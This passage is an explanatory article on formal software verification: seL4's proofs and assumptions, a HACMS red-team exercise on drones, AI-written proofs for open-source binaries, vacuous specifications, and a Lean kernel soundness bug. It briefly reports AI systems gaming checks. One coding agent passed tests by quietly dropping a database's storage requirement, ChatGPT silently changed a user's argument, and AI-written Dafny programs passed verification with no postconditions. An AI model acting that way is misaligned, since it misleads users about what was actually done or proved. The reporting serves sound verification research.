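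The proof came to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of conventional security certification, which comes to $87 million for a kernel of this size.

Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification of that code began in earnest. Verification revealed another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of the kernel compared the returned value with zero. The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about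 half of them to fix bugs.

Later changes could also take a lot of work to verify. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove, but a new kind of single-use capability, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiler

Functional correctness does not establish that the specified kernel is secure. The team later proved that the kernel can enforce a given access policy. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the integrity theorem as meaning that no component, whatever it does, can modify data unless the policy allows it. A camera program with permission only to send messages to a navigation program can change only its own state, the navigation program's message buffer and whether that program is waiting.

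Confidentiality, which means that no component learns about another without permission, is harder to carry over from specification to code. Suppose the specification allows either of two threads to run next. An implementation that runs one when a secret bit is 0 and the other when it is 1 meets the specification, but anyone who watches the schedule learns the bit. A confidentiality proof has to exclude such implementations. According to NICTA (2013), the research organisation where the team worked, the 2013 theorem did so only for systems where devices could not access memory directly or deliver interrupts, and it did not cover leaks through timing.

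All of these theorems are about C code, which a compiler could still translate wrongly. The team therefore added an automatic check that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that, with this check, the compiler and linker no longer have to be trusted. The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct, as Xavier Leroy did with CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the effort at three person-years. When John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs, the CompCert bugs he found were in a front end that the proof did not yet cover and in the hardware model.

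### A red team on board

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme to test whether such proofs could protect real vehicles from hackers. It hired penetration testers as a "red team" and gave them six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code.

The testers took over the original hobby quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the testers also compromised the original version of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, within an hour.

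The researchers then rebuilt much of the software. In the programme's second phase they put seL4 on each vehicle's mission computer, which talks to the ground station, and divided the software into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux with unverified camera software. This time the testers also got administrator access to the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. After six weeks they had neither got out of the partition nor broken into the vehicles by radio. In one flight test on the quadcopter, the aircraft kept flying after they destroyed the camera software.

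In February 2017 the helicopter flew under cyberattack with a safety pilot on board. An infected USB device tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software, and rogue camera software tried to change the route. Neither attack affected the aircraft's safe operation. In its final report, the red team found no failure of isolation in the formally verified components it had assessed.

Much of the helicopter's software still had no full proof. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system, and the researchers had written its new communication code in a language that prevents memory errors but does not guarantee correct results. The design worked because seL4 isolated the weak parts from the important ones and the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. A proof covering about 10,000 lines of C could thus protect a machine that also ran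 Linux.

However, the HACMS researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, so their results provide no evidence about the machine model. They also excluded radio jamming and assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, "including commands that would crash or otherwise destroy" the aircraft. Isolation keeps intruders from issuing commands, but it does not stop an authorised user from issuing a harmful one.

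### The published assumptions

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions in a list, seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, along with its table of recent address translations.
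- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Devices that write to memory directly, such as many network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. Such writes bypass the processor's memory protection, so the software that controls these devices needs its own proof.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

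The foundation comments on the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

In July 2026 the project reported that a failed assumption could crash the system. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug in verified versions of the kernel for 32-bit Arm processors. Programs can ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory, but the kernel did not check that the page was still mapped (its address still led to memory). A program with enough capabilities could map a page, remove the page table that led to it, and then request maintenance using the old capability. The processor would then raise a fault inside the kernel, crashing the whole system.

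Klein and colleagues had concluded in 2009 that the kernel can never crash as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The bug is consistent with that conclusion because the proof assumed that cache operations have no effect on the kernel, so the fatal request was harmless in the model. Every earlier release had the bug. The foundation rated it critical, though the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give components the capabilities needed to trigger it.

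The same release fixes a flaw in context switching, whose correctness is another of the proof's assumptions. The flaw could let one thread overwrite a value in another thread's register. The release also fixes a much worse bug in an unverified version for Intel-compatible processors, which could let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The proof seems to have limited the kind of damage possible, though one release is a small sample.

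No theorem about seL4 can stop a device's owner from installing another kernel. Hardware faults are also outside the proof. Repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer, and if someone can make the hardware misbehave like this, Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, concedes that "all bets are off". (Deliberate physical attacks on secure processors exploit the same gap.)

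### Leaks through speculation

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that work on processors behaving as their designers intended. A modern processor does not wait for the result of a test before going on. It guesses the result, runs the next instructions speculatively, and discards their results if the guess was wrong. Take this line, in which n is the length of the array a:

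if i < n then y := b[64 × a[i]]

An attacker first runs it many times with a small i, so that the processor will predict that the test succeeds. Then the attacker chooses an i for which a[i] lies beyond the end of a and holds a secret byte v. The processor predicts that the test will succeed, loads v, and uses it to load b[64 × v]. When the test fails, the processor discards y, but the memory around b[64 × v] stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible positions in b, and the position of the fast read reveals v.

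A proof that this line never reads outside the array a is valid in any model without speculation. Necula and Lee's model of the Alpha processor also omitted caches, so their checker could have accepted a proof for a program containing such a line. In the seL4 proof, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and a read changes nothing. Speculation does not change a program's results, so functional correctness and integrity still hold. Confidentiality holds only for the channels in the model, which do not include the cache.

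Time protection is an attempt to have the operating system close such channels. Kernels already stop one program from reading another's memory, but Sison (2026) points out in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that simply accessing memory changes hidden state in the processor. A kernel with time protection gives each partition memory that occupies a separate part of the shared cache. Whenever it switches partitions, it clears the core's private caches and record of past branches. It also pads each switch to a fixed length, because clearing a cache takes longer if the last program wrote a lot of data.

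Time protection depends on the processor, which must provide a way to clear all the hidden state that programs share in turn. It also works only between partitions, so it does not stop Meltdown, in which a program speculatively loaded kernel memory and then timed the cache itself, keeping both ends of the channel in the same partition. Verification of time protection for seL4 was still in progress in mid-2026.

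### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The same pattern appears in distributed systems, which run on several computers that cooperate over a network and should give right answers even when some of them fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct. The study found 16 bugs, many with serious consequences such as crashed servers.

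According to the paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, all 16 errors were where the verified code met the specification, the auxiliary tools, or the "shim" layer that connects the code to the operating system. A specification might, for example, leave open whether the system may carry out the same request twice. Fonseca's team spent more than eight months on the study and found no errors in the verified protocols, despite searching specifically for them.

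That is good evidence that the proofs worked, since protocols of this kind are hard to get right. But a correct protocol is little help to a user whose server has crashed. Testing is still useful for a verified system, and it is most useful at the system's edges, where the proofs rely on assumptions.

### seL4 in 2026

Heiser says the proofs have grown to well over a million lines. Electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO have been running seL4 since 2024. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. It also completed the functional correctness proof for the version of seL4 that can guarantee processor time to critical tasks, on 64-bit RISC-V processors. The proofs still apply only to a single processor core, although work on a multicore version is under way.

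Few kernels like this exist, mainly because verification takes so much work. Heiser estimates that the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel is about a thousand times larger than seL4, so if its specification were also a thousand times larger, a proof using the methods of 2009 would take around 11 million person-years. Splitting a system into isolated parts helps because people can verify each part separately. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can handle components of a few hundred lines.

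In 2009, Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel to take about six person-years instead of 11, because the tools already existed. They assumed that people would write the proofs. David Hardin of the aerospace company Collins writes in the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) that, with the help of AI agents, the barriers to using formal methods "are falling fast".

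## Machine-code proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In a project by the AI company Anthropic and the startup Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 180 million lines of machine-checked proof about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such libraries are ready-made components that other programs use for jobs such as reading a data format. The proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the results on 22 October. It argues that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so defenders need a way to prove that code has none.

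### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of the large job of writing a specification for each of the 123 libraries by using tests that already existed. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library comes with one or more short test programs for fuzzing. A typical one, for a library that reads the JSON data format, passes the input to the parser, frees the memory and exits. Some tests also contain assertions, which are lines that deliberately crash the program if a stated condition is false.

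A fuzzer runs such a test on one input at a time. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all inputs at once:

For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion.

Claude proved this for 239 test programs, or entry points. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish the same thing. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

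To see what the theorem adds, suppose a file format begins with a fixed four-byte marker. One byte then gives a length n, and n bytes of text follow, which the library copies into a 100-byte buffer. The copy is safe only if n ≤ 100. Working backwards, as with the heater, the prover has to show that the earlier code guarantees this. But all anyone knows about a byte is that n ≤ 255, and "n ≤ 255 implies n ≤ 100" is false. No proof exists until someone adds a length check. A fuzzer that picked bytes purely at random would get past the marker about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and until then the test would keep passing. (Real fuzzers do much better than that, because they keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further.)

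The Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that during this work Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

A person still needs to read these fixes after the proof succeeds, because a parser that rejects every file never crashes and so satisfies the theorem. Ordinary tests can miss similar problems. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests.

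### Why the proof is about the binary

The seL4 team proved its kernel's C code correct and later checked that the compiled binary behaved the same way. Anthropic and Theorem worked directly on the binary, as Necula and Lee had done in 1996. Necula and Lee's largest packet filter had 47 instructions. According to OpenNET, a binary in the new project has about 18,000 RISC-V instructions and about 600,000 lines of proof.

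Proving properties of machine code takes longer proofs than working from source, because one line of C becomes several instructions and the names and types that helped the programmer are gone. But it removes the compiler from the trusted base. One machine model also covers every programming language, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, whereas source-level proofs need a separate model for each. And nobody has to rewrite existing libraries in a language designed for verification.

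The model describes a program running by itself on a RISC-V processor under Linux. RISC-V is an open instruction set, much simpler than those of Intel's or Arm's processors. Four simplifications matter for anyone who wants to rely on the result:

- The program has a single thread. If two threads share memory, one can change a value between the moment the other checks it and the moment it uses it, and the proofs do not consider this.
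- The program is statically linked, so the library and everything it calls are in one file. This brings the standard C library into the proof. Most installed programs instead load their libraries when they start, and get whatever version the machine happens to have.
- The program has a fixed memory budget.
- Linux behaves as the model describes. When the program asks the operating system for input, for example, the proof relies on a description of what Linux does and not on the Linux code.

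The proofs also assume that the hardware works. Keles thinks the trusted base is still "huge", because the models of the processor and of a Linux process must be right and must be checked by some means other than proof.

### The computers people actually use

The proofs cover RISC-V binaries linked to musl, a smaller alternative to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 (Intel and AMD) or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc. The proofs therefore do not cover the binaries on an ordinary laptop.

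The proof is still good evidence about the laptop's copy, because a missing length check in the C source would normally cause an overflow on both processors, and the proof rules out that overflow on one of them. However, C leaves the result of some operations undefined, including signed integer overflow, and compilers may assume those operations never happen. One compiler can therefore delete a safety check that another keeps. Removing the compiler from the trusted base means the guarantee applies only to the output of one compilation.

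Proving the same things about x86 code takes more work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what two security companies believe is the first published proof covering a run of an x86 program with glibc from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Even a tiny program of this kind executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line as a RISC-V program with musl does.

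One of the routines it calls compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, the routine has 14 instructions, four of them branches. On x86, glibc picks the fastest version for the processor. On the companies' test machine, the proof had to cover a hand-optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

The theorem also applies only to one processor model, assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and allows the program to crash during start-up as long as every run that reaches the main program ends as specified. Like Anthropic and Theorem, the companies left out threads and dynamic linking. They began in mid-September, and the work took only about six weeks, using AI models and expert guidance.

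### Proving that the output is right

The 239 theorems do not necessarily show that a library's output is correct. A JSON parser that turned every number into zero would pass unless the test contained an assertion about numbers. Adding assertions to the tests lets the proofs cover correctness too. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that this matches the original, proving that the assertion never fails also proves that decompression recovers the input.

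Lean-zip has a proof of exactly this property. The project, led by Kim Morrison, implements a widely used compression format in Lean, and its theorem states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, whatever the compression setting:

decompress(compress(x, setting)) = x, for every x and every setting.

Few programs have a requirement this short that covers so much of what users want. A web browser's specification would be far longer. The formula is complete for users who only care about getting their files back. But it permits a compressor that returns its input unchanged, so the format and size of the output need separate requirements.

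The proof of lean-zip, a verified implementation of zlib, covers the Lean program but not the binary. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing lean-zip and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for Lean programs. The proof did not cover the runtime, but a proof about the binary would have had to, because the processor executes the runtime as well.

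In two cases, Anthropic and Theorem went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard implementation. The second proof is difficult because CPython is a large C program, and someone first has to turn its behaviour into formal rules. The proof could not show that these rules match what CPython actually does, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The two agreed on 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET describes the rest, which would be about 850 programs, as known edge cases.

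Google DeepMind attempted a much richer specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal, on Arm machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again some time after keys are stolen. A program could violate either property without crashing, and no fuzzer would detect the violation.

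In this project, a person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. People need to read only those 26,000 lines, but they are about ten times the size of the entire trusted base in the foundational proof-carrying code of the 2000s. Most of the human work in verification is moving to this trusted portion, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also argues.

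### The falling cost of a proof

The proof of seL4 had about 23 lines per line of C. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for CompCert, the verified C compiler, and says this kind of overhead is why so little software is verified. The figures for the Anthropic and Theorem project work out to about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, and therefore considerably more per line of C.

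Part of the increase comes from the machine code itself, since the proof must track every register and address. AI-written proofs are probably also longer than necessary, because nobody has much reason to shorten them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to "totally change the economics of formal verification" and called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce.

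At the time this was a forecast. A benchmark from September 2025 shows what models could do then. *Vericoding* was a new word for having an AI write code and a proof from a formal specification, in contrast to *vibe coding*, where it works from a description in ordinary language. The results in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) depended heavily on the proof language:

| Tasks | Language | Best single model | All models together |
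|---|---|---|---|
| 782 existing programs to verify | Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| 157 programs to write and verify | Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| The same 157 | Verus (for Rust) | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| 4,006 programming problems | Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The models do best in Dafny partly because an automatic solver fills in much of each proof, so they only have to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean they have to write more of the proof themselves. Adding a description in ordinary language to the formal specification did not help overall. The models together then solved slightly fewer of the 157 tasks in Dafny and considerably fewer in Verus.

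These were small, separate problems. Later tests were closer to real work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. By October 2026, Claude was proving theorems about binaries of 18,000 instructions that were not written to be verified.

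The "few weeks" this work took can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years of seL4, because the seL4 team proved functional correctness, whereas most of the new theorems show only that a program does not crash. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's announcement, so the human effort was not trivial either. The Signal proofs are a fairer comparison because their specification took careful thought, and they too suggest that finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's supply of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and wants people to name the properties proved instead of using that phrase.

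### Does anyone check before running the code?

In proof-carrying code terms, Claude has done the producer's work for 123 libraries, but there seems to be no recipient that refuses to run code without a valid proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications of those it could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components, and is inviting others to verify the results. An engineer can therefore check a proof, but the software that installs one of these libraries on a laptop does not require one, and could not use the published proof because it concerns a different binary.

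Proof size is another difficulty. If a line of proof averages 40 characters, 600,000 lines come to 24 megabytes for a program of at most 72 kilobytes, a ratio of more than 300 to one, compared with three to one for the packet filters. A server could handle this, but a phone that repeated the check for every library at every update would do a lot of work for little benefit. More likely, a software distributor would check each proof once and sign the binary. The user would again be trusting a signature, but one that stands for a completed proof check as well as the sender's identity.

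The distributor would also have to decide what the proofs must show. In the 1996 scheme, the recipient wrote the safety policy and the producer had to meet it. Here the specifications come from the libraries' own fuzz tests, which is reasonable as long as the developers are honest and want their bugs found. A malicious developer could write a test that calls one harmless function and attach a valid proof that it never crashes, even if the rest of the library sends the user's passwords to an attacker.

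## Accepted proofs with wrong or empty specifications

An honest developer can also end up with a valid proof that means very little. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this postcondition:

The output is in order, so no element is larger than the one after it.

If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out that program, but still allows one that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], since the values 1 and 3 occur in both. The usual fix is to require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, in which every value occurs exactly as often as it did in the input.

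For whole numbers, requiring the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input leaves only one possible output for each input. But this postcondition only concerns the output, so it doesn't limit how the program produces it. The program could try every possible order until it finds the sorted one, which for 20 different numbers could mean checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders and take 77 years at a billion a second. It could also use any amount of memory or send a copy of the list to a stranger.

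If no input satisfies a contract's precondition, every program meets the contract, because the contract only requires something when the precondition holds. Logicians call such a contract vacuously true.

### Verified programs without postconditions

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written Dafny proofs have this kind of defect. Dafny programmers write postconditions in "ensures" clauses. If a routine has no such clause, Dafny still checks some basic properties, such as termination, and reports success if they hold.

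They distinguish three failures:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but the program's postconditions never refer to the specification, which is in a separate file.
- The postconditions refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

To measure the second failure, they rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and the Dafny compiler translates it into Python. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming exercises.

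| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition, probably because the example in the system's prompt has none either. The example instead has a list of test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. On LiveCodeBench the verifier accepted 92% of attempts, but only 55% passed the tests.

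The figures of around 2% are less informative than they look, because the check behind them tests only for a name from the specification file. It rejects a useful postcondition that the model wrote out in full and accepts a named condition that is always true.

For the third failure, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which translated the programs into Rust and counted a component as verified only if its postconditions referred to the specification. On one benchmark, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 1,545 of 6,870 were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

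Another check, Post2Exe, examines the specification directly. It turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition only requires a result of at least 0. For the list [5, 3, 7], this postcondition accepts 0, so it is too weak. On the second benchmark, 1,316 attempts were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. The other 781 seemed to have correct programs with faulty specifications.

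These percentages probably don't carry over to other systems, because they come from one model and short exercises, and the most striking ones depend on a single prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found a different pattern with another verifier, where language models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions but only 31.4% of the functions verified. Failed verification is safer than an accepted proof of a wrong or empty specification, because a rejected proof doesn't mislead anyone.

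### Translating ordinary language

Most requirements start out in ordinary language, and AI systems increasingly translate them into formal statements, a task called autoformalisation. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful.

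*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for contradictory assumptions. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions most likely contradict each other. The researchers added the test after a problem with a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. Two assumptions in the formal statement could not both be true, even though a translation of the statement back into ordinary language had seemed faithful.

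Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, and that the task is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

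The remark makes sense only if N exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, N does not exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark. But Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

To know when to refuse, the translator would have to determine for any polynomial whether N exists. Even for a single n, no algorithm can always tell whether such an equation has a solution, a problem as hard as telling whether a program ever finishes. The existence of N depends on every n. With nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could always tell whether such an equation has a solution could not always tell whether N exists. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to harder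 questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

The argument is sound, but like Rice's theorem it applies only to a system that must be right in every case. A translator could demand a proof that N exists and refuse the text if the author has none, just as a recipient of proof-carrying code refuses a program without a proof, though it would then reject some meaningful texts. Rules for software are also more often vague than undecidable, and no calculation would reveal what a company meant by "reasonable precautions".

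In practice, translations fail in much simpler ways. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader, Jack McCarthy, who could not find one of those formalised statements without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

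### When the text and the formal proof differ

In the other examples in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the formal statement is correct. In one, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, so Lean's acceptance of that proof was no evidence for the user's argument.

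Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

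Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as a check of the written proof. They accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their objection matters to mathematicians, who read proofs to learn why a theorem is true. It matters much less for proof-carrying code, because the recipient doesn't read a written argument and only needs the formal statement to be the right one.

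### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gave readers four questions in November 2026 for any theorem that someone describes as checked in Lean:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second, independent checker accept it?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mistake like this does little damage because nobody can prove the result, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is dangerous.

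Answering the first question can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the strongest evidence for the statement to be that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a random error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

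Sometimes the code doesn't include the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not contain the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Compiling can be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question is needed because Lean lets authors add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Someone could add the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, but Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on.

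Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's claims. Six checkers accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that their pages left out. Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The checkers caught none of these overstatements, though the sample is small and comes from one site.

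### The Collatz bug

Buzzard's fourth question guards against errors in the checker. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lothar Collatz conjectured nearly a century ago that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof.

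The disproof was bogus because it exploited a bug in the kernel, as De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the trees occur inside another type, the list. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to process such a definition. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply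 an ill-formed expression and use it to derive False.

The postmortem mentions no genuine theorem that depended on the bug. Such a theorem is unlikely, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary code rejects the ill-formed expression. An attacker had to use a special program to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura, Lean's creator, objected that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to catch these errors itself.

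Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped. It still accepted the disproof because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed, that the disproof also exploited. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was unaware of any case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that then breaks down too. The postmortem, published two days later, provides counterexamples: an AI specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, Lean's release notes describe another bug for which nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. A second checker therefore catches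 many errors, but not those that both checkers share or that an attacker can exploit in combination.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that runs the four additional checkers now included with Lean. One is Breitner's con-leche, whose proof of consistency rules out programming mistakes in the checker. A compiler bug could still make con-leche behave incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A false proof would then have to get past versions built with two unrelated compilers. The consistency proof still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

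### Testing the specification itself

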